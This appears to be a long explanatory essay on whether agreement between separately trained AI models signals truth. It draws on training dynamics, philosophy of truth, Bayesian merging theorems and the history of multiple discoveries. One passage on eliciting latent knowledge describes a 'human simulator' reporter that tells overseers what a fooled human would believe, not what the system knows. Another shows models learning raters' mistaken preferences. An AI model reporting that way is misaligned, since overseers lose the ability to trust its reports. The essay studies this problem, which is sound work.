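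A more basic difficulty is that both theorems assume an agent's success and infer its accuracy from that. They don't show that training will produce a successful agent, and Richens and Everitt point out that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data leave undetermined. On questions nobody can check, a supervisor can't know that two agents are succeeding, and so can't use the theorems to justify trusting their agreement.

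### Natural abstractions

Models could predict events equally well but use different concepts, which would make it hard to tell whether they agreed. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, thinks this is unlikely. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that people, AI systems and other capable learners will tend to find the same concepts because of how the world is structured. For example, a litre of air contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone across the room can predict nearly everything about its effect on them from its temperature, pressure and a few other quantities. Any learner that has to summarise the air therefore has a reason to develop the concept of temperature.

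Wentworth and David Lorell later proved a version of this for what they call natural latents. A latent is an unobserved quantity that a learner uses to explain what it observes. A bent coin's bias towards heads is a natural latent because it meets two conditions. Once we know the bias, seeing one batch of tosses doesn't help us predict another, and we can estimate the bias from either batch alone if the batches are large.

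Suppose one learner uses a quantity that meets the first condition and another uses a quantity that meets the second. Given the first learner's quantity, the two batches are independent. But the second learner can calculate its own quantity from either batch and get the same value. Two independent calculations can always match only if nothing is left to vary, so the first learner's quantity must already fix the second's. If both quantities meet both conditions, each learner can translate its concept into the other's. (Real batches give only approximate estimates, and there is an approximate version of the proof.)

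The proof assumes that the two learners already make the same predictions. It can explain why models with accurate predictions would share concepts, but it applies equally to models that make the same inaccurate predictions. The wider hypothesis is an empirical claim, as is the related Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks encode the world more similarly as they improve. Even if both hypotheses are true, models could share a concept and still hold the same false beliefs about it, just as two astronomers with the same concept of a planet can both be wrong about how many planets there are.

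### Predicting what people write

Pre-training corrects a language model to match what people write, which is often, but not always, true.

Suppose 80% of the texts that discuss whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon say it is, and 20% correctly say it is not. The usual penalty in pre-training is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the words that actually came next. The table shows the average penalty for models that give different probabilities to the false statement.

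| Probability given to the false statement | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3.69 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.93 |

If 80% of the training text on a question gives the same wrong answer and the other 20% gives the right one, a language model predicts that text best by giving the wrong answer a probability of 80%. If it instead gave the right answer a probability of 99%, its average training loss would be more than seven times as high. More data and a larger network bring the model closer to 80%, so in this case getting better at prediction doesn't make it more truthful.

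If two models each pick an answer at random according to these probabilities, both will give the false answer 64% of the time and the true one 4% of the time. When they agree, they are right about 6% of the time. If each instead gives its most probable answer, as a user might prefer, they will always agree and always be wrong. They share misleading evidence, like the jurors in Dietrich and List's theorem.

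However, a good predictor has to learn separate averages for different kinds of text. Suppose that five in six of these texts are travel articles, 95% of which repeat the myth, and the rest are books by astronomers, 5% of which do. Overall, 80% of the texts still repeat it. A model that can tell which kind it is reading will predict 95% for the articles and 5% for the books, which reduces its average penalty from 0.50 to 0.20. Pre-training therefore rewards it for learning what astronomers would say, and a developer or user may be able to get that answer by asking for it.

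Training on prediction also rewards models for separating facts from beliefs, at least to some extent. In a story where a whole family expects to find a cake that the dog has already eaten, the next line is likely to describe an empty plate, and a model that tracked only the characters' beliefs would predict the wrong line. Some text also consists of measurements, such as tables of tide heights, which a model would predict better by understanding the Moon's pull than by learning any amount of folklore about the tides.

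These points weaken the claim that a text predictor must adopt whatever view is popular. They offer little protection when experts share the error, because there may be no group of writers whose texts a model would predict better by learning the right answer. Unless measurements elsewhere in the data expose the mistake, training will reward every company's model most for learning it.

### Learning what raters believe

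Later stages of training use scores, often from people, instead of text prediction. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky points out that human raters make systematic errors, so the explanation that best fits their ratings also predicts their mistakes.

Suppose that 70% of raters prefer a fluent false answer to a clumsy true one. A network that learns to predict ratings will give the false answer a higher score, which accurately reflects what most raters prefer. A language model trained to get the highest score will then give the false answer nearly every time, even though 30% of raters preferred the true one. Hiring ten thousand raters instead of ten reduces the effect of individual slips, but the larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the same preference.

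Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described a deeper version of this problem in their 2021 report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible action. People watch the predicted video to judge whether the diamond is safe. But a thief could put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The predictor would have to represent the theft to predict the video correctly, while the people watching would see nothing wrong.

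The obvious remedy is to train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" from the predictor's internal calculations. The developers train it on cases where they are confident of the answer. Two different kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond and puts what it finds into words. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would conclude and gives that answer.

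| Case | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is there and the video shows it | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it behind a fake picture | "No" | "Yes" |

If the training cases resemble the first two rows, the two reporters will get the same scores. Adding cases like the third helps only if the developers have discovered the trick. If they haven't, they will label those cases "yes", and training will penalise the direct translator for answering correctly.

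Training might favour either reporter. The predictor may represent the vault so differently from the way humans do that translation is very complicated, which would give the human simulator an advantage. But simulating a person's reasoning takes a lot of computation, and if Wentworth is right about shared concepts, "the diamond is in the vault" might be easy to find. Christiano and his colleagues considered several ways to favour the direct translator, and for each one they described a scenario in which it could fail. They wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so these failures don't show that human simulators are likely in practice.

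Suppose two companies build such systems separately. The systems would agree if both had direct translators, because both would report the truth, but they would also agree if both had human simulators, because the same fake picture would fool the person each one simulates. Both systems could be far better than any human guard at stopping thieves, and their agreement would still be no more reliable than a human's opinion when a picture is fake enough to fool a human. If one had a direct translator and the other a human simulator, they would disagree about the fake picture, which would give people a reason to inspect the vault.

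### Models trained on other models

When a developer trains one model on an older model's answers, those answers serve as ground truth, so training penalizes the new model for being right where the older one is wrong. Developers can reduce this problem by filtering the answers, for example by keeping only programs that pass tests or mathematical answers that match a known result. Errors that the filter can't detect remain in the training data.

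The same thing can happen through the web. Suppose people repeat the myth about the Great Wall in 80% of their texts, and models come to write half of all texts on the subject. If the models also repeat the myth 80% of the time, its overall share stays at 80%. If they always give their most probable answer, which is the myth, its share rises to 90%, and the next generation of models will learn from texts that make the myth look even more widely accepted.

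Some of the similarity between today's chat models has nothing to do with truth. A fair coin has no correct next result, so a good predictor should give heads and tails equal chances. Yet chat models asked to flip a coin can heavily favour one side. This kind of bias tends to appear during the tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Shared turns of phrase are probably a similar case. Anyone who takes growing similarity as a sign that models are approaching the truth has to subtract this part first, and on many questions it is hard to tell how large it is.

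### How the pull depends on the question

Most current language models go through all of these kinds of training, so different arguments apply to different questions within the same model. Outcomes can correct its programming, and raters can correct its medical advice, but perhaps nothing can correct its views on what will happen in a century. Even training on outcomes depends on how well they are checked, since a program can pass a weak set of tests and still be wrong.

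The arguments differ most on questions that nobody checks. A model's answers to these questions depend partly on habits it learned elsewhere. Training can remove a faulty habit if it also causes errors in answers that developers check. But if the habit affects only unchecked answers, training doesn't penalize it, and every model that learned it from the same texts can keep it.

| Argument | Questions checked by outcomes | Questions checked by raters | Questions never checked |
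|---|---|---|---|
| Truth is an attractor | Toward truth, if the error affects the outcome | Toward truth where raters can recognise it | Toward truth only if the same error spoils checked answers |
| World-model theorems | Toward an accurate model, for agents that succeed at enough varied tasks | Toward a model of what earns approval | No prediction |
| Natural abstractions | Toward shared concepts, alongside accurate predictions | Toward shared concepts, even if the raters are wrong | Toward shared concepts, but not necessarily true answers |
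| Models learn what people write | Toward common written errors until outcomes correct them | Toward common written errors that raters also hold | Toward whatever the relevant texts most often say |
| Models learn what raters believe | Little pull, unless raters also score the answers | Toward the raters' beliefs, true or false | Toward truth for a direct translator, toward what people would believe for a human simulator |
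| Models learn from other models | Toward inherited errors that the check misses | Toward inherited errors that raters miss | Toward inherited errors of any kind |

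## Philosophical arguments: is truth what ideal inquirers would agree on?

The arguments about training distinguish truth from the opinions that learners settle on. Some philosophers, however, have held that a true statement is simply one that investigators would agree on if they inquired well enough for long enough. If they are right, ideal inquirers cannot converge on an error, and the only worry about actual models is how far they fall short of the ideal.

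Agreement sometimes makes something true. A banknote, for example, is money only because people accept it as money. In other cases agreement is only evidence. If twenty thermometers read 15°C, the air is probably at 15°C, but breaking the thermometers wouldn't change the temperature. Philosophers who define truth by ideal agreement claim that the two are connected as closely as a banknote's value and its acceptance, while someone who uses agreement to check an answer only needs it to be evidence. A person can therefore reject the definition and still trust agreement as evidence, or accept the definition and distrust every actual consensus because no actual inquirers are ideal.

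### Peirce's final opinion

In his 1878 essay *How to Make Our Ideas Clear*, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce argued that we understand a concept fully when we know what practical effects we expect its object to have. For example, calling something hard means that many other things won't scratch it. Peirce thought that the only effect of real things is to cause beliefs, so he asked how a belief in something real differs from a belief in a fiction. He answered that "the truth" means the opinion that everyone who investigates is "fated" to agree on in the end, and that the real is whatever this opinion is about. He used "fated" to mean only that something is sure to happen, as death is.

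Peirce gave the speed of light as an example. One person works it out from the transits of Venus, another from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and others from laboratory apparatus or electrical measurements. Their results may differ at first, but they move closer together as each person improves their method.

Peirce allowed that human perversity could lead everyone to accept an arbitrary proposition for as long as our species lasts. Their agreement would not make it true, because he held that the true opinion is the one investigation would reach if carried far enough. If another species investigated the question after our extinction, it would eventually reach that opinion.

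To explain why investigation should lead to one conclusion, Peirce compared it to a method for calculating the cube root of 2. The method starts with any three numbers. Each new number is three times the sum of the last two, plus the number before them. Dividing any number in the list by the next one and adding 1 gives an estimate of the cube root. Starting from 1, 1, 1, the next numbers are 7, 25, 97, 373 and 1435, and the last two give 1.25993. The correct value is 1.25992. If we had carelessly written 100 instead of 97, the estimate would still reach 1.25992 four numbers later.

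Raïd and Belabas (2001), in *Quine, critique de Peirce*, point out that the method does not always work. Starting with three zeros gives no answer, and the estimates never converge for infinitely many sets of irrational starting numbers. They take this as a sign that Peirce was too optimistic about where honest inquiry must lead.

The method also fails when the mistake is in the rule, and this failure matters more for shared errors. If we double the sum each time instead of tripling it, the estimates settle at about 1.353. Two people who made this mistake could start from different positive numbers, work separately, and eventually agree to as many decimal places as they liked. The method corrects a slip in one step because later steps don't repeat it, but it can't correct a mistake in the rule because every step repeats it.

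Peirce became more cautious over time. His 1878 text called the convergence of opinion a "great law", and he later changed "law" to "hope". The philosopher Cheryl Misak built on this more cautious view in *Truth and the End of Inquiry* (1991). On her reading, Peirce was describing what we commit ourselves to when we call a belief true, namely that it would stand up to all further evidence and argument, however far anyone pursued the question. She does not read him as defining truth or predicting that inquiry would ever finish. *Truth, pragmatic theory of* (Heney, 2022) quotes her description of the project as "exploring truth's role in assertion, belief, and inquiry". Misak's version is much easier to defend, but it is less useful to someone with an answer that nobody can test, because they learn only that a true answer would survive the tests.

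### Ideal conditions and ideal discussion

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam defended the related view that a statement is true if it would be justified under ideal conditions for finding things out. He compared these conditions to a frictionless surface, which nobody can make but real surfaces can approximate. On this view, a statement can be true even if nobody can justify it today, but its truth can't be independent of all possible justification.

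Putnam argued against what he called metaphysical realism. According to *Truth as Sort of Epistemic* (Wright, 2000), the clearest consequence of that position is that a theory could be perfect by every standard people use to judge theories and still be false. Someone whose brain had spent its whole life in a vat, with a computer supplying false experiences, might hold such a theory. Putnam thought this supposed possibility made no sense.

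In 1990, Hilary Putnam said that the best conditions for judging a statement depend on the statement. For "There is a chair in my study", one would ideally stand in the study in daylight, with good eyesight and a clear head, and look. He denied ever having meant that one ideal state of inquiry would settle every question, though many readers had taken him to mean this.

This is more modest. If "good conditions" means whatever it takes to get the answer right, the claim that opinions formed under good conditions are true is empty, so everyone can accept it. Wright argues that the claim has content only if we can describe the conditions without relying on the idea of getting the answer right. Such conditions are easy to describe for judgments about a chair, but much harder for a mathematical argument too long for anyone to read or a forecast about the next century.

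The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas idealized the discussion instead. In the early 1970s, he argued that anyone who claims a statement is true promises that others could come to agree with it through argument alone. In his ideal discussion, everyone has an equal chance to speak, question and object, nobody deceives or threatens anyone, and only the better argument changes people's minds.

This rules out agreement that comes from fear, flattery or rank. But a fair discussion can't supply evidence that the participants lack. People without microscopes could argue freely and sincerely for centuries without discovering bacteria. Habermas later gave up the definition because he accepted that even a very well justified claim could be false.

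### Facts that nobody can recover

Suppose that in 1800 someone shuffled a pack of cards, looked at the top one, and burned the pack without telling anyone what the card was. Investigators will never agree on which card it was. If truth is what they would eventually agree on, then it isn't true that the card was the queen of hearts, and the same goes for each of the other 51 cards, even though it was surely one of the 52.

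Peirce anticipated this objection. He mentioned forgotten details of history and the lost books of the ancients, and replied that we can't know in advance that any particular question is unanswerable. Only a few years earlier, he pointed out, nobody would have expected to learn what distant stars are made of, and nobody could say what science would fail to discover if it continued for a million or a billion years. This is a good reason not to declare a particular question hopeless, but it gives us little reason to think that every question can be answered, since more time doesn't help if no trace of the card survives.

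Another reply is to accept the strange consequence. The British philosopher Michael Dummett argued that anyone who ties truth to what people can know must stop assuming that every statement is either true or false. Wright uses this to answer an objection Putnam raised against the idea of a complete final inquiry. If investigators establish that nobody will ever verify or falsify a statement *P*, they can't also settle whether *P* is true, so no inquiry can discover everything. Wright replies that this is a problem only if *P* is either true or false, which a follower of Peirce does not have to assume. The reply is consistent, but it seems hard to accept in the case of the card.

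Putnam eventually gave up the view that truth is what ideal inquirers would agree on. By the mid-1990s, he accepted that "Lizzie Borden killed her parents with an axe" may be true even if nobody can ever establish it. In 1893, a Massachusetts jury acquitted Borden of murdering her father and stepmother, and people have argued about the case ever since. If she did kill them, that alone makes the sentence true.

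Wright thinks truth can still be connected to knowledge despite this. On his more moderate version of Putnam's earlier view, every statement has conditions under which someone could tell whether it is true, but those conditions need not be within everyone's reach. A witness in the house would have been well placed to find out, even though we no longer can be. The same goes for the person who looked at the card. However, this view no longer supports Peirce's picture of opinions converging over time, because the best moment to learn who committed a murder may be the moment it happens, and later investigators can all agree and be wrong.

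### Whether theories can approach a limit

The American philosopher W. V. Quine raised another objection to Peirce's picture in *Word and Object* (1960). The sequence 1.4, 1.41, 1.414 approaches the square root of 2 because each number is nearer to it than the last, but Quine argued that "nearer than" is defined for numbers and not for theories. It is unclear, for instance, what it would mean for one account of heat to be three times as close to the truth as another.

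*Quine and the limit assumption in Peirce's theory of truth* (1998) argues that Quine's own account of knowledge can be used to define when one theory is nearer to another, so he must either give up that account or concede part of Peirce's theory. Raïd and Belabas also weaken the objection by showing that mathematicians can define a limit without a measure of distance, using only neighbourhoods (sets of nearby points) chosen so that a sequence can't have two limits.

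They then try to construct such a limit for theories. They treat a theory as a function that takes in measurements and returns predictions. A sequence of theories converges if, for every set of measurements, the predictions settle on a single value. This gives an exact meaning to the idea that science is getting closer to something, but it requires every theory in the sequence to use the same kinds of measurement, and scientists often introduce new ones. It also leaves out what a theory says about what exists. In the eighteenth century, many scientists thought heat was an invisible fluid called caloric. A theory of caloric and a theory of moving molecules could make nearly the same predictions about a cooling cup of tea while disagreeing about what heat is.

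Quine's objection is therefore weak when the answer is a number, as with the speed of light, but stronger against the claim that whole theories will converge.

Quine's deeper objection was that there may be no single best theory to converge on. He thought it likely that, even if scientists had a perfect scientific method and all the sensory evidence that people will ever receive, "countless alternative theories would be tied for first place". The interpretations of quantum mechanics may be a real example. In the many-worlds interpretation, every possible outcome of a measurement occurs in some branch of reality, while in hidden-variable interpretations only one occurs, determined by facts that the standard description leaves out. Miller points out in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that the interpretations share the same mathematics but differ over what it describes.

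Ideal investigators could therefore settle on different theories, or all choose the same one for reasons unrelated to its truth. Quine described scientific method as guided partly by a taste for simplicity and a taste for old ideas. Investigators who share those tastes may agree on one theory even when the evidence supports its rivals equally well.

Peirce could have replied with his rule about meaning. He thought it foolish for Catholics and Protestants to believe they disagreed about whether the communion wine becomes blood if they expected all the same effects from it. Likewise, two theories that predict all the same effects might be one theory in different words. Miller, less drastically, limits the scientific consensus on quantum mechanics to what all the interpretations share. Both replies defend agreement about what we will observe, but neither gives any reason to trust agreement about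 which of the tied accounts is correct.

### When inquiry changes the facts

Suppose nobody has ever entered a certain sealed tomb, and the only good way to find out whether anyone has is to go in. Someone who went in would believe, correctly, that a person had now entered the tomb. If truth is what investigators would believe under good conditions, then "Nobody has ever entered the tomb" is false even though nobody has entered it.

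Philosophers call this mistake the conditional fallacy. It equates how things are with how an investigation would turn out, even though investigating could change how things are. In 1982, the philosopher Alvin Plantinga published an especially awkward example, the statement "Conditions for inquiry are ideal." If conditions were ideal, ideal inquirers would presumably notice and believe the statement. The definition therefore makes the statement true now, so anyone who accepts the definition has to conclude that conditions are already ideal.

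Wright proposes a repair that compares belief and truth only within the imagined investigation:

If investigators examined *P* under good enough conditions, *P* would then be true if and only if they would then believe it.

This principle handles the tomb example. Once someone has gone in, the statement that nobody has entered is false, and the person inside believes it is false. It also handles Plantinga's case, because it no longer implies anything about present conditions. But for the same reason it isn't a definition of truth, since it doesn't settle whether a statement is true when nobody investigates it. Wright thinks it still preserves Putnam's central claim, since a theory that investigators would accept under good enough conditions could not be false under those conditions.

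Agreement can also change the facts. If several models predict that a bank will fail, depositors who believe them may withdraw their money and cause the failure. The prediction would then be correct, but this would not show that the bank was weak before the models made it.

### When agreement is evidence

Even if truth is not the same as ideal agreement, agreement may still be a sign of truth. Philosophers have proposed tests for when it is.

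In *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), Wright introduced a property he called cognitive command. A subject has this property if we can know in advance that, whenever two people disagree about it, at least one of them has fallen short, for example by lacking information, reasoning badly or letting a prejudice influence them. He makes exceptions for disagreements that arise from vague words or from differences in how much evidence people require. Similarly, if two cameras pointed at the same scene produce different pictures, something must be wrong with one of the cameras or with the conditions in which it took the picture. Humor may lack cognitive command, because two people who disagree about whether a joke is funny may both have made no mistake.

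If a subject lacks cognitive command, agreement may show only that people have similar tastes. In a subject that has it, disagreement shows that someone has made an error, but agreement doesn't rule out error. People can share a flaw that leads them to the same wrong answer, just as two cameras with the same lens defect produce the same smudge.

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), the British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that what matters is why people converge, not whether they do. In science, we can hope that the best explanation for convergence will involve the way things are. Williams thought people might also come to agree in ethics, but the best explanation would not be that they had all discovered the same moral facts.

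Colour shows how the reason for agreement can matter. Nearly everyone agrees that ripe tomatoes are red, partly because of the light tomatoes reflect and partly because human eyes are alike. Animals with different eyes would group objects by colour differently. Agreement about a tomato's mass does not depend on human eyes in this way, because very different instruments can measure mass.

Williams's test is useful only if the explanation is detailed enough to describe how the fact led to the belief. Saying "they agree because it is true" is not enough. We can give a detailed explanation for agreement about the speed of light, because each instrument would have given a different reading if light had travelled at a different speed. The equivalent question for two models that agree is whether they would have given a different answer if the truth had been different.

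Some philosophers reject his contrast between science and ethics. They argue that moral facts can also explain beliefs, as when people come to oppose slavery because it is unjust. Mathematics is another difficult case, because numbers don't act on anyone's senses. The philosopher David Wiggins suggested that people can agree in such a case because there is nothing else to think. People agree that 7 + 5 = 12 because the reasons for it leave no alternative. But to apply this explanation to an unreadable proof, someone would have to know that the reasons in it leave no alternative, which nobody has been able to check.

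### Miller's conditions

The philosopher Boaz Miller (2013) asked when we can trust a consensus that we can't check independently. He argues that a consensus is probably based on knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation for it. That means ruling out luck and what he calls epistemic misfortune, in which misleading evidence or shared prejudice keeps people wrong and leaves them little chance of noticing. It also means ruling out agreement for reasons unrelated to truth. In 1956, for example, leading geneticists wrote a report on atomic radiation for the US National Academy of Sciences that concealed major disagreements among them about safe doses. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim the subject as their own, and that the public couldn't cope with uncertainty.

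In *The epistemic significance of consensus* (2003), the philosopher Aviezer Tucker treated shared knowledge as one of several hypotheses that might explain a consensus. Miller reports that Tucker thought it the best explanation if the group is large, nobody has coerced its members, and no shared interest or bias could account for their agreement. On this view, it would be a remarkable coincidence if many different biases pushed people toward the same conclusion.

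Miller disagrees. From the mid-1950s, medical researchers believed for about thirty years that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, when the cause was bacteria. An eminent scientist had seemed to refute the bacterial theory, physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies earned more from long-term treatment with antacids than they would have from a single course of antibiotics. These influences had little in common, but they all supported the same mistake.

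Miller therefore proposes three conditions, each of which a group can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Social calibration.** The members use the same formal methods, the same standards of evidence and the same basic description of what they are studying. Otherwise their agreement may be only verbal. Delegates at a United Nations conference in Cairo in 1994 agreed on a text that left the meaning of "reproductive rights" open to interpretation.
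- **Apparent consilience of evidence.** Several kinds of evidence, which rely on different assumptions, all seem to support the conclusion, and the group isn't ignoring evidence against it. Miller asks only that they seem to agree because scientists have no single accepted method for combining different kinds of evidence.
- **Social diversity.** The group includes people with different backgrounds and interests. Miller imagines that studies of several kinds all find passive smoking harmless, and that we then learn that tobacco companies paid for every one of them. The evidence looks as varied as before, but we now have a better explanation for the agreement.

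Miller wrote about communities of scientists, but it is also sensible to ask whether models meet the conditions. Two models that learned an answer from the same web pages would do badly on the second condition. The third condition is harder to apply because AI companies compete with one another but may all profit from models that please their users.

His conditions make it more likely, but not certain, that a consensus rests on knowledge. Applying them requires knowing how people came to agree, not just how many agree.

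### Theorems about merging opinions

Mathematicians have proved that, under certain assumptions, Bayesians who start with different opinions will end up agreeing. Bayesians express their opinions as probabilities and revise them by a fixed rule, raising the probability of hypotheses that made new evidence likely and lowering the probability of those that made it unlikely.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known result in 1962. Suppose that two people see the same endless series of observations, and let *P* and *Q* be the probabilities that each gives to everything that might happen. Suppose also that whenever *P* gives an event probability zero, *Q* does too. Then, with probability 1 according to *Q*,

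the largest value of |*P*(*A* | first *n* observations) − *Q*(*A* | first *n* observations)|, over all future events *A*, approaches 0 as *n* grows.

The second person is therefore certain that the first person's predictions will come to match their own. If the two people give probability zero to exactly the same events, each is certain that their predictions will merge, no matter how far apart they started.

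The condition about zeros is easy to overlook. Suppose a bent coin lands heads 70% of the time. Anna thinks the figure might be 50%, 70% or 90%, with probabilities of 60%, 10% and 30%. Ben and Cara are both certain that it is either 50% or 90%. Ben gives 50% a probability of 30%, and Cara gives it a probability of 90%. All three watch 100 tosses, and 70 land heads.

| Person | Possibilities allowed | Chance of heads before the tosses | Chance of heads after 100 tosses |
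|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50%, 70%, 90% | 64% | 70% |
| Ben | 50%, 90% | 78% | 50% |
| Cara | 50%, 90% | 54% | 50% |

Anna finds the truth because she considered it unlikely but possible. Ben never will, because he gave it a probability of zero, and no amount of evidence can raise a probability from zero. He moves toward 50% because it explains the tosses better than 90% does, so he and Anna will disagree permanently.

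Ben and Cara began 24 percentage points apart and now agree almost exactly on a wrong figure. More tosses will only make them more certain of it. A fair coin gives 70 or more heads in 100 tosses only about once in 25,000 attempts, so an ordinary person in their position would suspect that something was wrong, but Ben and Cara have left themselves no other hypothesis to consider.

The theorem also concerns only predictions of the observations themselves. If the three of them had relied on a newspaper that exaggerated the number of heads, their predictions of what it would print next could still have merged perfectly. Models trained to predict text could likewise agree on what text comes next, even if that text is inaccurate.

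In 1982, Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved that Bayesians converge on the truth under certain conditions. Their result applies to statements in a formal language that contains arithmetic and some terms for describing the world. They assumed that any two possible worlds in their framework would differ in some piece of evidence. As the evidence accumulates, a Bayesian's probability for any statement in the language then approaches 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, except in a set of worlds to which the Bayesian initially gave probability zero. Two Bayesians who give probability zero to the same statements will also come to agree with each other.

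The assumption about evidence excludes Quine's tied theories, which by definition fit all the evidence equally well. The exception covers Ben and Cara because they assign probability zero to the coin landing heads 70% of the time. The theorem guarantees that they will find the truth, but only according to the probabilities they assign.

The American philosopher Gordon Belot argued in 2013 that the result is a liability for Bayesians, because they have to be certain in advance that their opinions will converge to the truth. They must be certain even when their opinions would fail to converge for a great many possible series of observations, and by one mathematical standard for most of them.

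## The historical record: independent discoveries and shared mistakes in science

Theorems about merging opinions describe idealised reasoners, but historians can study real ones. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz independently invented calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace independently arrived at the theory of natural selection. Scholars call such cases multiple discoveries, or multiples. When people working separately keep making the same discoveries, a natural explanation is that they have found something real.

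### What lists of multiples can prove

In 1922, the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 multiples, which are discoveries or inventions made independently by more than one person. They asked whether inventions become inevitable once a culture has the necessary knowledge and tools. The sociologist Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961) and argued that every discovery is in principle a multiple. A discovery credited to one person may only look unique because others dropped the problem once they heard it was solved. Merton also pointed to Henry Cavendish, who left many of his findings unpublished. Other scientists later made the same discoveries without knowing of his work.

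Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber examined 264 multiples and counted how many people had made each one. In 1963, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed that blind luck could produce nearly the same counts. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded men, each reaching for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. Some apples are grabbed by nobody and others by several men at once. If discoveries work this way and μ is the average number of people who make each one, the chance that exactly *k* people make a given discovery is

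μ^*k* e^(−μ) / *k*!

This is the Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent chance events coincide. In Price's example μ is 1.

| People who made the discovery | Merton's multiples | Price's apples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unknown | 368 |
| 1 | not counted | 368 |
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 1 |

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, in *Abstracts 1-199*, reports that the Poisson distribution predicts almost all the variation in Merton's counts and in Ogburn and Thomas's. The distribution also implies that people miss more than a third of possible discoveries, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that discoveries are inevitable.

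The fit doesn't prove that discovery is a matter of luck either. Lists of multiples leave out discoveries that one person made or that nobody made, which are the cases that would distinguish the two explanations. Simonton ran six simulations that varied assumptions such as whether scientists hear about each other's successes and failures. All six produced the same distribution of multiples, but they differed in how many discoveries nobody made. A high average could also reflect a culture that was ready for the discoveries, since the formula doesn't specify what determines μ.

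The formula also has no term for whether an idea is true. If many scientists could easily make a particular mistake, the number who made it could follow the same distribution.

Independent simultaneous discoveries are less common than the famous examples suggest. Clancy estimates in *How common is independent discovery?* that 2–3% of academic findings involve simultaneous discovery. In structural biology, where teams confidentially register the shapes of proteins before publication, the figure was 2.9%. Michaël Bikard's *Idea Twins* (2020) found 10,927 pairs of papers that later authors frequently cited together in the same brackets. The papers in each pair tended to be similar in wording and close in date. However, Bikard's method only finds papers that other scientists cited, which can include mistaken ones.

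Important problems attract more competition, which helps explain why the best-known discoveries are so often multiples, meaning that more than one scientist made them independently. The rate of multiples depends heavily on how often scientists choose the same problem. A supervisor gives two models the same problem, so the low rate of multiples in science does not imply that the models will disagree.

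### Same discovery, same background

Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, thought that multiples, or independent discoveries of the same thing, confirm the truth of a discovery, though he added in passing that scientists have sometimes reached the same errors independently. He also saw multiples as proof that scientists who live far apart respond to much the same social and intellectual forces. This makes agreement weaker evidence of truth, because a shared influence can lead people to the same idea whether or not it is right. Darwin and Wallace, for example, both recalled that Thomas Malthus's essay on population had helped them arrive at natural selection.

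The discovery of energy conservation shows how hard it is to establish that people found the same thing independently. Energy can change form, as when friction turns motion into heat, but the total stays the same. In 1959, the historian Thomas Kuhn asked why so many scientists had come close to this idea between 1830 and 1850. He studied twelve of them and, as Bowler and Morus (2020) explain, emphasised three influences: an interest in engines, the availability of processes that convert one kind of power into another, and a philosophy of nature that encouraged people to look for unity among natural forces.

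Later historians have questioned parts of this account. Kragh (2009), in *Conservation and controversy*, points out that we recognise only in hindsight that even the two leading figures, Julius Robert Mayer and James Prescott Joule, discovered the same thing. The Danish engineer Ludvig Colding started from the religious belief that the forces of nature expressed God's essence and so could not be destroyed. His teacher told him to find experimental support, and in 1843 he reported that the heat produced by friction was proportional to the work done. But Colding also counted thinking as a force. In 1856, he argued that as intellectual life developed, it used up the forces of nature, so that the physical world was, in modern terms, continuously losing energy.

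Colding's experimental results were closer to other investigators' results than his philosophy was to theirs. In 1847, he calculated that 3.7 joules of work produce one calorie of heat, about 12% below the modern figure. A number like this is easier to compare across investigators than a general doctrine about forces.

*Kuhn Revisited*, a paper for a July 2026 history of science conference, expands Kuhn's list of discoverers from 12 scientists to 20. It concludes that virtually all of them had contact with some of the others or knew of their relevant work. The 20 discoveries therefore don't amount to 20 separate confirmations, though some independence remains, since Colding had not heard of Mayer or Joule when he wrote his 1843 paper.

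### The mistakes missing from the lists

People who compile lists of discoveries usually start with what scientists now accept. Suppose independent investigators reached each of 200 findings twice, and 150 were true and 50 were false. If textbooks later drop the false ones, a historian who collects repeated discoveries from textbooks will find 150 cases of agreement and no errors, even though one in four of the original findings was false.

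Physicists once disputed who had first discovered a kind of radiation that does not exist. In 1903, the French physicist René Blondlot announced that he had found N-rays, which he detected by looking for slight changes in the brightness of a faint light. Dozens of scientists reported seeing the effect, and a few people claimed to have found such rays first. The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in 1904 and, in the dark, secretly removed a prism that the experiment required. Blondlot's team kept reporting the same readings. Observers were judging a faint light by eye, so those who hoped to see the effect could easily believe they had.

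### Forty-eight chromosomes

A more ordinary mistake lasted much longer. Human body cells normally have 46 chromosomes, the structures that carry DNA, but from the 1920s to the mid-1950s most biologists believed the number was 48.

In 1912, the Belgian biologist Hans von Winiwarter counted 47 chromosomes in men and 48 in women. Theophilus Painter, a zoologist in Texas, wrote in 1921 that he had found only 46 in his clearest specimens, but he was unsure of the number and settled on 48 in 1923. The two men disagreed about whether men have a Y chromosome, which made it harder to notice that they had made the same error, counting 46 chromosomes besides the sex chromosomes instead of 44.

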